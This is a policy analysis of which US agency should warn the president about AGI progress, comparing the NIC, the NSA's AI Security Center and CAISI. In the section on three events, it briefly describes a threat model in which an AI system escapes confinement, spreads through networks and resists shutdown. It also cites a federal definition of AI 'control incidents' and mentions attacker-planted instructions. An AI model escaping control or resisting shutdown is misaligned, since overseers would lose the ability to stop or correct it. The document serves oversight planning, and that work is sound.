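# Which US Agency Should Be Responsible for Warning of Advanced AI and AGI Progress

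## What a warning of AGI would be, and who holds which part of the job now

Strategic warning is a judgment, given early enough to act on, that a major threat or change is developing. Governments have mostly wanted such warnings about armies and weapons. For example, an analyst might see a neighboring state call up its reservists and move fuel toward the border, conclude that an invasion is likely, and tell the head of government while there is still time to reinforce or negotiate.

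A US president might want to be warned when AI systems are about to reach, or have reached, a dangerous level of general capability. As of December 2026, no single US office is clearly responsible for giving this warning, though several do part of the work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the National Intelligence Council (NIC) inside it writes assessments for all of them. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an AI Security Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests the most capable models by agreement with the companies that build them. The Energy Department has its national laboratories.

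Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Senate subcommittee testimony by a director at the research organization RAND, describes human-level or superhuman intelligence across "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks. The Washington Times (2025) extends the definition to all cognitive domains. A system that programs better than nearly anyone but cannot run a laboratory experiment might meet the first definition but not the second, so two offices could reasonably disagree about whether to issue a warning. In the Washington Times story, the CIA's deputy director called the date of AGI's arrival "still unclear" and said his agency was preparing for it.

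### How strategic warning works

Warning starts from indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that a feared development has become more likely. Analysts choose them in advance because almost anything can look like a sign in hindsight, and because with a written list they have to explain why they ignored an item.

A good indicator appears much more often when the event is coming than when it isn't. Suppose analysts put the chance that a laboratory will reach AGI within a year at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then observe something four times as likely to happen if the laboratory will reach AGI in that time as if it won't. The odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. A press release claiming a breakthrough would barely change the estimate, since companies issue those in either case.

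The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) suggests watching for possible signs of AGI, namely AI that can automate research and development, work on its own over long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. The report describes a forum that the Federation held in the US Capitol in September 2025 for about 80 people from government, industry and research. Participants thought that most existing benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, measure progress toward these abilities poorly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, co-hosted the forum and helped pay for it, and participants spoke without attribution, so the list is best read as the opinion of people already worried about AI.

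It also has a weakness as a warning list, because an AI system that can automate research and development is arguably what the warning should come before. The more useful sign is a partial one, such as a rise in the share of a company's research that its AI does, and the company is best placed to measure that.

An office also needs a threshold, a level of confidence at which it speaks up. It can make two errors. It can stay silent before a real event, or it can raise a false alarm, and lowering the threshold trades the first error for the second. The trade can be put in symbols. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the harm that a timely warning would have prevented. Silence costs *pM* on average and speaking costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so the office should speak when

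*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is 10%. The analysts in the example above would have warned at 17% but not at 5%.

There are no agreed figures for *F* and *M* in the case of AGI, and *F* may be large. Mitre testified that countries' perceptions of AGI could become as critical as the technology itself, and that miscalculation could lead to preemptive strategies or arms buildups. A mistaken report that a Chinese laboratory had pulled ahead could help cause the crisis it was meant to prevent. If that error is as bad as a miss, the threshold for warning rises to 50%. A mistaken report about an American company might delay a product by a few weeks and damage the office's credibility somewhat, which is a reason to warn much sooner.

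*M* shrinks with time, because a warning that arrives too late prevents nothing. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote in *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) that warning is valuable for the time it gives decision-makers to pre-empt a crisis or prepare for it. The paper is about using AI to forecast geopolitical crises, but the same point applies to forecasting AI progress.

Finally, a warning needs a named recipient who has the authority to act and knows to expect the message. If an office posts a careful assessment on its website and no one in the White House reads it, the office has not warned the president.

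### Three events an office would have to catch

The phrase "AI reaches a dangerous level" describes quite different events, and an office well placed to detect one may miss another. Three of these events make a fair test of any office considered for the job.

A warning could concern a breakthrough at a foreign laboratory. In his spoken testimony, Mitre listed technological surprise, with China getting ahead, among the contingencies the government should plan for. The first danger he described was a "wonder weapon," such as an ability to find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defenses so well that one strike would leave the enemy unable to respond in kind. He also told the senators that, historically, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. An office that watched only for a Chinese laboratory to train a remarkable model could therefore miss the Chinese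 military putting good models to use at scale, a slower and perhaps more important development. In both cases, most of the evidence is abroad, and some of it is secret.

Another is a breakthrough inside an American company. Mitre asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. A company could also use such a model for its own research for months without announcing it or selling it to anyone, and officials would have no satellite images or intercepted calls to alert them. Mitre said one of the basic difficulties is that the government is not developing the technology. He also warned that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" to people without expertise who want to build weapons. A warning about that danger would be most useful between the company's discovery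 and the public release.

The channel worked in a recent case. On December 2, 2026, the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement, summarized in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, about what the latest American models can do against encryption. Companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies, found no immediate and widespread threat, and urged faster upgrades. Their warning included a judgment of the threat and came quickly enough to be useful. But it began with companies that chose to come forward, and it concerned one narrow skill.

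The remaining event is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the authority of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot promptly stop. Mitre described an AGI that breaks out of its confinement, moves through computer networks on its own and, in the extreme case, resists attempts to switch it off. Officials now have a term for milder versions, "control incident." On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, joined the NSA and CISA in publishing voluntary practices for AI developers. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by one or more AI agents that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that an attacker induced, for example by planting hidden instructions in text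 the agent reads, do not count as uninstructed.

A control incident can fall well short of a loss of control, since an operator may end it in minutes. Such incidents, and the "near-misses" that the agencies defined alongside them, are therefore natural indicators that a loss of control could follow. But an agent that has escaped its operator could leave only hours to give warning, whereas intelligence analysts may have months to build a case about a foreign laboratory.

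### Why someone should own the judgment

The owner of a warning is the office that must issue it and is accountable if it is missed or wrong. Suppose there is no owner, and in one month of 2027 NSA testers find that a new model's hacking skill falls just under their threshold, CAISI's testers notice that the same model can work unattended for days, and intelligence analysts learn that a foreign service has been trying to steal it. Each office reports accurately on its own part, but no office has to decide whether the three reports together warrant telling the president that night. If things go badly, each can show that its own part was right.

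Several speakers at the Capitol forum called the government's efforts fragmented and focused on today's systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar division of responsibility under Executive Order 14409, President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity. Five bodies, led by the NSA, share the task of building a classified benchmark for AI models and a process for early access to them. Six, led by the Treasury, share the related task of creating a framework under which companies would disclose their models. The Service noted that the appropriate roles for some of the technical work remained unclear.

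One argument for leaving the job spread across several offices is that if one office owned the warning, a president's staff could silence it by pressuring that office alone. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, offers some support for this concern. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings could be altered or muted, though others thought the closeness might bring the center prominence and money.

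Still, other offices could keep testing and collecting evidence, and could dissent from the responsible office's judgment. Making one office responsible would mean that a particular person could be held accountable for deciding not to warn.

Any agency responsible for the warning would need staff with the technical depth to tell a real capability from a staged demonstration and to draw out what a model can do. It would need access to AI companies, ideally including unreleased models they use internally. It would also need links to policymakers that get its judgment to the president quickly and without softening it. The candidates differ widely on these needs. The three events also make different demands. Technical depth matters in all of them, but access to American companies helps little against a secret laboratory in China, and a route to the president that is fast enough for the foreign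 case could be fatally slow in a loss of control.

### The division of 2024 and what remains of it

The government came closest to assigning responsibility for this warning in October 2024. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-25, split the testing of AI models by subject and by whether the tests were classified. Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute that later became CAISI, was to be the government's main contact with AI developers and to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, on subjects including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and the models' autonomy. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department took nuclear and radiological risk, chiefly through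 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

Biden also set out how agencies should report the results. Agencies that tested a model had to share their findings with the Institute within 30 days, subject to classification rules. The Institute had to report to the president at least once a year through his national security adviser, and the Energy Department had to send him a separate yearly assessment of nuclear risks. One subject on the Institute's list, whether a model could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities, came close to AGI warning itself.

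For about a year and a half, one small office in Commerce was supposed to see everyone's test results and had a channel to the president, but it was still some way from being responsible for warning of AGI. Its yearly report had to cover the findings of completed tests, whether any fixes were necessary and had worked, and how adequate the methods were. The instructions for the report did not call for a forecast. A yearly schedule is also better suited to auditing than to raising an alarm, and the testing depended on the companies' consent.

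Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for analyzing threatening foreign AI. The public text has no equivalent of the yearly reports on frontier models and does not list Commerce among its addressees. A classified annex may assign more duties.

Two other developments make it less clear who holds which part of the job. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but by September it had not released the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director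 Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and CAISI and the AI Security Center both have new official names that include the term.

| Office | Part of the job it holds, December 2026 | Source |
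|---|---|---|
| ODNI, including the NIC | Analysis of foreign AI that threatens the United States | White House, June 2026 |
| NSA, including its AI Security Center | Lead on classified benchmarks of models' cyber capability | Congressional Research Service, July 2026 |
| CAISI | Safety assessment of new models; no permanent head | AP, November 2026 |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | AI for national security missions and help in securing companies' models; the 2024 order to test for nuclear risk has lapsed | White House, June 2026 |
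| National Cyber Director and CISA | Joint public statements with the NSA on cyber dangers | The Paypers, December 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination across agencies and one report on risks and opportunities | Outlook India, October 2026 |

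## The case for the National Intelligence Council and the ODNI centers

ODNI coordinates the agencies that already warn presidents about foreign threats, so it is the natural first candidate. Hardly anyone has argued in print that its National Intelligence Council should be responsible for warning of AGI, so the case for the council rests on its mandate, methods and record.

### How an estimate is made

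The council's best-known product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a written judgment on one question that the council issues on behalf of all 18 intelligence agencies. Most requests for estimates come from senior civilian and military policymakers, including congressional leaders, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee could, for example, request one on whether a Chinese laboratory could reach AGI within two years. The council can also start an estimate on its own initiative if the Director of National Intelligence authorizes it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. An estimate on AGI would therefore not require a request from the White House.

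A National Intelligence Officer, the council's senior specialist on a region or subject, then writes the terms of reference, which set the questions, divide up the drafting and fix a schedule. The agencies comment on them. At this stage the agencies would have to agree on a definition of AGI, before anyone had a conclusion to defend.

Next, one or more analysts from ODNI or any of the agencies write a draft, though an outside expert can also write it. The council reviews the draft and sends it to the agencies. Their experts comment on it, and their representatives meet to agree on the wording. Finally, the heads of the agencies consider the text. The Congressional Research Service writes in *Intelligence Estimates* that the coordination process "can be quite lengthy."

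An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in the estimate. In 2002, for example, most agencies took Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes as a sign that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The Energy Department's analysts, who knew a lot about enriching uranium, correctly objected that the tubes were probably for something else. A dissent like that could matter a great deal for AGI, because a few technical specialists might understand a new model better than everyone else working on the estimate.

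Sherman Kent ran the CIA board that wrote the estimates before the council existed. His once-secret history of the process (Kent 1975) lists formal dissent as a separate step, along with post-mortems, which looked for gaps in the intelligence, and validity studies, which checked old estimates against events. Few of the other candidates have a comparable tradition of evaluating their own forecasts.

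The agencies express uncertainty on two scales. They describe how likely an event is in set phrases that ODNI's standards for analysts tie to ranges of probability, such as "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%. They also state high, moderate or low confidence in each judgment, depending on how good their sources and reasoning are. Analysts could call AGI within a year very unlikely and have low confidence in that judgment.

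This vocabulary works badly for warning. An analyst who put the chance of AGI at 17%, above a warning threshold of 10%, would have to write "very unlikely," and a busy reader might stop there. The estimate would need a separate statement that the probability, though low, had crossed a threshold officials agreed on in advance.

The authority of an estimate also makes its errors more dangerous. In September 1962 Kent's office published a special estimate that judged the Soviet Union unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. American reconnaissance found the missiles the next month. The CIA's collection of his essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, calls the estimate "one of the greatest estimative blunders" in the history of US intelligence. Careful coordination among agencies didn't prevent the error, and may have made the wrong answer look more reliable than it was.

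### Mission centers and the lost warning officer

An estimate is a single document that may not be updated for years, whereas ODNI's mission centers follow a subject from day to day. Each center combines the agencies' work on its subject and borrows much of its staff from them. The National Counterterrorism Center is the best known. Until 2025, ODNI also had centers for weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats and foreign influence operations.

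A center for AI could keep a list of indicators up to date, ask the agencies to collect whatever was missing, and notice when separate reports were related. ODNI already had a small Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology. In 2025, The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* proposed turning that office into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, which would write all-source analysis, plan collection, and serve as the agencies' contact with private companies on new technology.

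But centers depend on the agencies' willingness to share intelligence. In late 2025 the FBI stopped passing some intelligence to the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks, according to former officials cited in *‘Little lily pads’*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. The center's head had tried to investigate the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk, and FBI leaders thought he was exceeding his authority. An AI center that asked questions about an American laboratory could easily provoke a similar quarrel.

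The council once had an official whose whole job was warning, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a post that dates from the late 1970s. This officer had no region or subject to defend, and looked across all the agencies' reporting for threats that the specialists were discounting. Charles Allen, who held the post in 1990, warned in the last week of July that Iraq was likely to go to war with Kuwait. Most senior officials did not act on his warning, and Iraq invaded on August 2.

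ODNI appears to have abolished the post around 2011, leaving each subject's own analysts to warn about it, though the public record of the decision is thin. This makes some sense for Russia or Iran, which specialist teams follow every day. AGI doesn't fit as clearly under one subject, so the officers for China, cyber threats, weapons and economics could each reasonably expect one of the others to raise the alarm.

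### What the intelligence agencies can offer

The National Intelligence Council starts with more evidence about a breakthrough at a foreign laboratory than any other candidate. CAISI can test a Chinese model once its developer releases it, but to learn about an unreleased model, the government needs intercepted messages, human sources, or records of chip purchases and power use. The NSA and the CIA each collect some of this, and the council can draw on all of it.

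The council's judgments also reflect the agencies' agreement, or at least record their disagreements. If the CIA told a president that China was two years from AGI and the NSA told him it was five, he would probably believe whichever answer he preferred. Preparing a joint estimate would force the two agencies to explain the difference.

The Director of National Intelligence also has a regular way to reach the president. ODNI leads the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary that the agencies prepare for the president, and can include a new judgment in it without waiting for a full estimate. This partly makes up for slow coordination, though the president might not believe an unwelcome item.

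In section 4(e) of NSPM-11, Trump also gave the director a new instruction to "prioritize the collection and analysis" of foreign AI that threatens US national security, economic security or competitiveness. It covers foreign AI applications, policies and what the White House calls the technology stack, which includes chips, data centers, data and models. The instruction would cover tracking a Chinese company's computing power, its newest model and the Chinese army's use of that model. Trump told the secretary of state to develop a strategy for sharing the director's findings with allies.

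The public text of section 4(e) still falls well short of a duty to warn. Trump set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for many of the memorandum's other tasks, but none for this one. He didn't assign the work to the council or any other office, or require a report to himself. He let the agencies decide what would count as alarming, and an agency could comply by moving twenty analysts from one subject to another.

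Other readers have paid the instruction little attention. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, concentrate on contracts, autonomous weapons and the testing of AI that the government itself uses. Vinh Nguyen, once the council's most senior cyber analyst, thinks the directive is meant to manage the government's dependence on technology that private companies built and that it cannot replicate. That is a fair description of most of the text, and it suggests that Trump's staff were thinking mainly about using AI.

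The Special Competitive Studies Project's January 2025 memo to the incoming president, *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, called on the next director to have the council and the emerging technology office identify which new technologies would matter most for American security and competitiveness. The two offices would then produce regular "net assessments," comparisons of American and foreign capabilities, with help from private companies at home and in allied countries. They would brief Congress and the public on the results every year.

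The council's findings would also lead the CIA, the NSA, the Treasury and the agency that analyzes satellite images to shift resources toward foreign technology, above all in China. Some of these subjects would move into the top two tiers of the official list of intelligence priorities. The council would also keep a library of good unclassified analysis from companies, universities and think tanks, and use it in the President's Daily Brief. Of these changes, the library would probably help the most with AI, since outside researchers publish a great deal about Chinese models and the agencies have few secret sources on some technical questions.

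A net assessment would be a real change for the council, whose estimates cover foreign developments without directly comparing them with American capabilities. To judge whether a Chinese laboratory is about to overtake the leading American one, an analyst has to know how good the American one is, including its unreleased models. The council doesn't readily have that information, and the rules on contact between intelligence officers and American companies make it hard to get. This lack of access, the council's main weakness as an owner, is therefore a problem even for the foreign half of the job.

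The proposal is also mainly about economic competition with China. It calls for better analysis of technology in general and does not propose a duty to warn of AGI. The Cipher Brief article makes nearly the same recommendations, in places word for word, so the two should count as one source.

The CIA has said more in public about AGI than the council has. In a July 2025 interview with The Washington Times, deputy director Michael Ellis said that AGI, if it emerges, could "fundamentally reshape the intelligence business" and national security more broadly. He expected particular effects on drones and on cyber attack and defense. He said the agency wanted to avoid technological surprise and named three groups looking at different approaches to AGI: its Directorate of Science and Technology; its research arm, CIA Labs; and In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that backs young companies on behalf of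 the intelligence agencies. He declined to give details.

The breadth of that search matters for warning because an office that watched only for enormous training runs could miss progress on other routes to AGI. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have described Chinese work on routes besides larger language models, including brain-computer interfaces and AI that learns by controlling robots. But Ellis was describing research and investment, and he didn't say that anyone at the CIA had a list of indicators or a duty to tell the president when one appeared. He also conceded that the intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough.

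None of this helps much with the other two events. The council's estimates and section 4(e) both concern foreign developments, so they would not cover a US company that had automated its own research unless a foreign service was trying to steal the result. Coordination among 18 agencies is also far too slow for a loss of control that unfolds within hours, though a center with a staffed watch floor might pass on a company's call for help.

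### The DeepSeek surprise

The agencies have had one public test on foreign AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called V3 in December 2024 and another called R1 in January 2025. It claimed that R1 beat a leading OpenAI model on several benchmarks and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. Within days its app was the most downloaded in over 120 countries. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

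The Cipher Brief article lists what an attentive analyst could have seen beforehand. Chinese media had published admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, describing its pursuit of AGI and its large offices. Its home city, Hangzhou, ran the country's biggest voucher program for computing power, worth up to about $34 million a year to developers. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried the chatbot as early as the fall of 2024.

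Some of these signs are weak evidence. Chinese journalists praise many startups, and Hangzhou offered vouchers to developers in general, so neither fact would have done much to distinguish DeepSeek from companies that achieved little. Such signs are easy to list in hindsight. The writings of outside specialists who had studied the company were much better evidence, as was the preview of R1 that DeepSeek put online in November 2024. About two months before the full release, an analyst with the right skills could have tested the preview and written a note on what it implied about the cost of advanced AI.

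Critics infer from officials' surprise at DeepSeek's work that the agencies did some initial research but went no further, so no warning about its significance reached the people who needed it. As the article acknowledges, this is hard to check because much of the agencies' work is classified. An analyst may have written an excellent warning that nobody read. American AI companies were also surprised, although they had far more technical talent and a strong commercial reason to watch their competitors.

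Ellis's concession about weak monitoring is better evidence, because he was a serving official with access to the classified record. But he had a motive to criticize the agency, since he was also promising that its new leaders would change its culture.

The failure seems to have been more one of judgment than of collection. DeepSeek published its models openly, and government employees were using them, but nobody was both able to see their importance and responsible for reporting it. This supports making one body responsible for warning, but it weakens the case for choosing the council, because the council's advantage is its access to secret sources and the government lacked technical understanding of public ones. The agencies' strengths would be more useful for tracking a secret laboratory, though they would still need someone who understood the stolen documents.

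### Cuts and repairs, 2025–2026

The council's ability to do this work has shrunk since DeepSeek. On August 20, 2025, then-director Tulsi Gabbard announced a restructuring called ODNI 2.0. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, she moved the core functions of the centers for weapons proliferation, cyber threats and foreign influence into the council and ODNI's Mission Integration directorate. ODNI explained that the centers were redundant because people on the council already followed these subjects. An official told Axios that the foreign influence center would lose 19 staff (*Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*, 2025).

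Gabbard also abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which ODNI described as the council's intended arm for long-range forecasting. Its main product was a report on global trends every four years. Her team reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards to push a political agenda. Outsiders can't judge that claim without the draft. Either way, the council lost the unit whose work came closest to forecasting what AI might look like in five years. In the same announcement, Gabbard told IARPA, the intelligence agencies' advanced research fund, to put near-term problems ahead of long-term concepts.

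The exact size of ODNI's workforce is classified, and the public figures are inconsistent. ODNI promised a cut of "nearly 50%" in the fact sheet and "over 40%" in the headline of its press release. It also said it had already shed more than 500 people, nearly 30% of its staff, since Gabbard's arrival. NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff*, published at the time, put the current workforce at nearly 1,850. That is hard to reconcile with 500 departures from a starting workforce of about 2,000, unless the two counts treat borrowed staff differently.

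The cuts continued in 2026. Gabbard left in June, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no national security experience, acting director. Within days Pulte had fired six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). On July 28 he announced a 30% staff reduction and a fifth, "near final" round of terminations, without saying how many people were affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

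| Date | ODNI staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 2,000 | The Spokesman-Review |
| August 2025 | Nearly 1,850, with a cut of nearly half planned | NOTUS; ODNI |
| Mid-June 2026 | About 1,300 | The Spokesman-Review |
| July 2026 | Little more than half the 2025 figure | The Spokesman-Review |

For AGI warning, the losses inside the council matter more than the agency's total job cuts. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (July 2026) described a wholesale hollowing out of the council. About 20 people had left or lost their posts, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis of China, Russia and Europe, and ODNI had put the council's top official on leave. Without its senior China officer, the council is poorly placed to write about Chinese laboratories.

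The council also lost its main author in 2025, when the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with it during a feud between the CIA and ODNI, according to the November Reuters article in The Straits Times. The council had relied heavily on CIA analysts, and two people familiar with the matter said it now produced assessments more slowly. The officials who described the split said its effects persisted after Gabbard's departure. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully" in the daily brief and the council's work, and an ODNI official said output was close to historic levels. If the critics are right, the CIA, which has said more than any other agency about preparing for AGI, no longer writes for the body meant to combine all the agencies' views.

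Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has begun to repair some of the damage. He wants to return ODNI to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*. By early November he was asking some of the people ODNI had sent back to their agencies to return, according to NBC News reporting relayed in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). One US official told Reuters that Clayton recognizes the council's value. He also leads the Super Intelligence Force, so he may have little time for the council.

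Rebuilding will take a while. Borrowed analysts can return in weeks, but people who understand both Chinese politics and how AI models are trained are hard to find, and AI companies can pay them far more than the government does.

### AGI in the assessments and bills of 2026

The agencies' public documents from 2026 treat AI as a serious threat, but public accounts of them do not describe a judgment about AGI. ODNI's Annual Threat Assessment, released on March 18, included a section on technological challenges for the first time, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a summary by the think tank BISI. The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report* quotes the agencies' description of AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century" and describes their concern that adversaries are using it to strengthen their armed forces, cyber operations and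 influence abroad. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) mentions AI's use in combat and its role in economic competition.

These are mostly judgments about what adversaries do with AI now or might soon do. In September, the journalist Ken Klippenstein went further in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026), writing that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats, without the talk of extinction found in the news. This reading suits his argument that fears of catastrophe are hysterical, but it also fits the coverage of the March report. The council may have reached a quite different conclusion in a classified estimate on AGI.

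Congress has been more interested in how the agencies use AI. The House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). It would also increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov. The Senate committee's version would rearrange ODNI's leadership, with a deputy director and several new assistant directors, according to BillTrack50's summary of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. A chief AI officer might hire people who could also read a Chinese technical paper, but running the agencies' own software is a different job from forecasting AI progress elsewhere.

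Congress gave a clearer instruction about AGI to the Pentagon. The defense bill that House and Senate negotiators agreed on in December 2025 would require the secretary of defense to form an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" of senior leaders to study the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). Trump signed the bill that month. The committee is outside ODNI and answers to the Pentagon's leadership.

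## The case for the NSA's AI Security Center

The National Security Agency has far more contact than the National Intelligence Council with the American companies that build the most capable models. Its AI Security Center works only on AI, and since June 2026 the agency's director has had a formal say in which models are good enough at hacking to need early government scrutiny. Hardly anyone has argued in print that either the center or the council should warn the president about AGI. The case for the center rests on its mandate, the director's new powers, and the NSA's AI work so far.

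### What the center is for

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects national security systems, the government networks that carry classified or military information. General Paul Nakasone, the outgoing director, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). An NSA study had found that securing AI models against theft and sabotage was a major national security challenge, according to Schneier on Security's *NSA AI Security Center*. The center took over the agency's scattered work on AI security. Nakasone housed it in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*.

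The center therefore belongs to the protective mission, but Nakasone wanted it to draw on the agency's foreign intelligence mission too. He said it would be the agency's focal point for "leveraging foreign intelligence insights." For example, if intercepted messages showed that a foreign service was trying to copy a company's model, the center could tell the company what to guard. The center would also develop evaluation methods and risk frameworks, and work with companies, national laboratories, universities and some foreign partners, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. In remarks republished by the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, said in 2024 that the center could add value by protecting intellectual property and defending models.

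*Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's own web page, defines its job as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." If a spy poisoned a model's training data so that the model overlooked one kind of malicious code, the case would clearly fall within the center's job. Nothing on the page suggests that the center should forecast when a laboratory will automate its own research. The center usually publishes technical advice, such as the May 2026 guidance on a protocol for AI-driven automation (NSA, 2026).

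The center's current name, Super Intelligence Security Center, reflects the administration's new term for AI and doesn't enlarge this mandate.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. He had postponed a signing planned for May 21 because he didn't want to impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Section 3 of the order is the part that matters for warning.

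Trump gave the work in section 3 to the Treasury secretary, the secretary of defense acting through the NSA director, and the secretary of homeland security acting through the head of CISA. They had 60 days and had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others. Trump did not mention the AI Security Center, and the authority belongs to the NSA director. The center probably does much of the technical work, though, because its mandate includes evaluation methods and Biden told it in 2024 to write similar tests.

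The officials must first "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. Such a benchmark might ask a model to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and use that code to take over a second computer. The officials must also set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model." Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that keeping the benchmark secret stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

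The NSA director then makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. The sentence giving him "such a determination" follows one about setting the threshold, so his job could be to set the threshold, judge each model against it, or both. Most commentators assume that he at least judges the models.

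The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," which the developer and the government choose together. For example, a power company might get the model early to find and repair weaknesses in its systems. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements and to limits on use.

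The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from the end of training. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research, and plans to give it to partners on May 1. Under the access provision, the government might first see the model in April, when the company could already have been automating its research for three months. The provision on models under development allows the company to bring the model in earlier but does not require it.

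Trump specified that section 3 does not authorize a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting system. He may have lacked the authority to go further. A software security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress," because existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit their models.

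Section 3 contains no instruction to warn anyone. Once the director designates a model, officials can ask for access and help choose partners, but the director doesn't have to tell the president what the model means for the country.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said the government had met its deadline and was discussing next steps (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

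The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *View*, which also relays a Politico report that the tests would cover only top-tier products from American developers. The White House told developers in August that it would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A Chinese open-weight model as surprising as DeepSeek's R1 would therefore fall outside the framework because of both its origin and its open weights.

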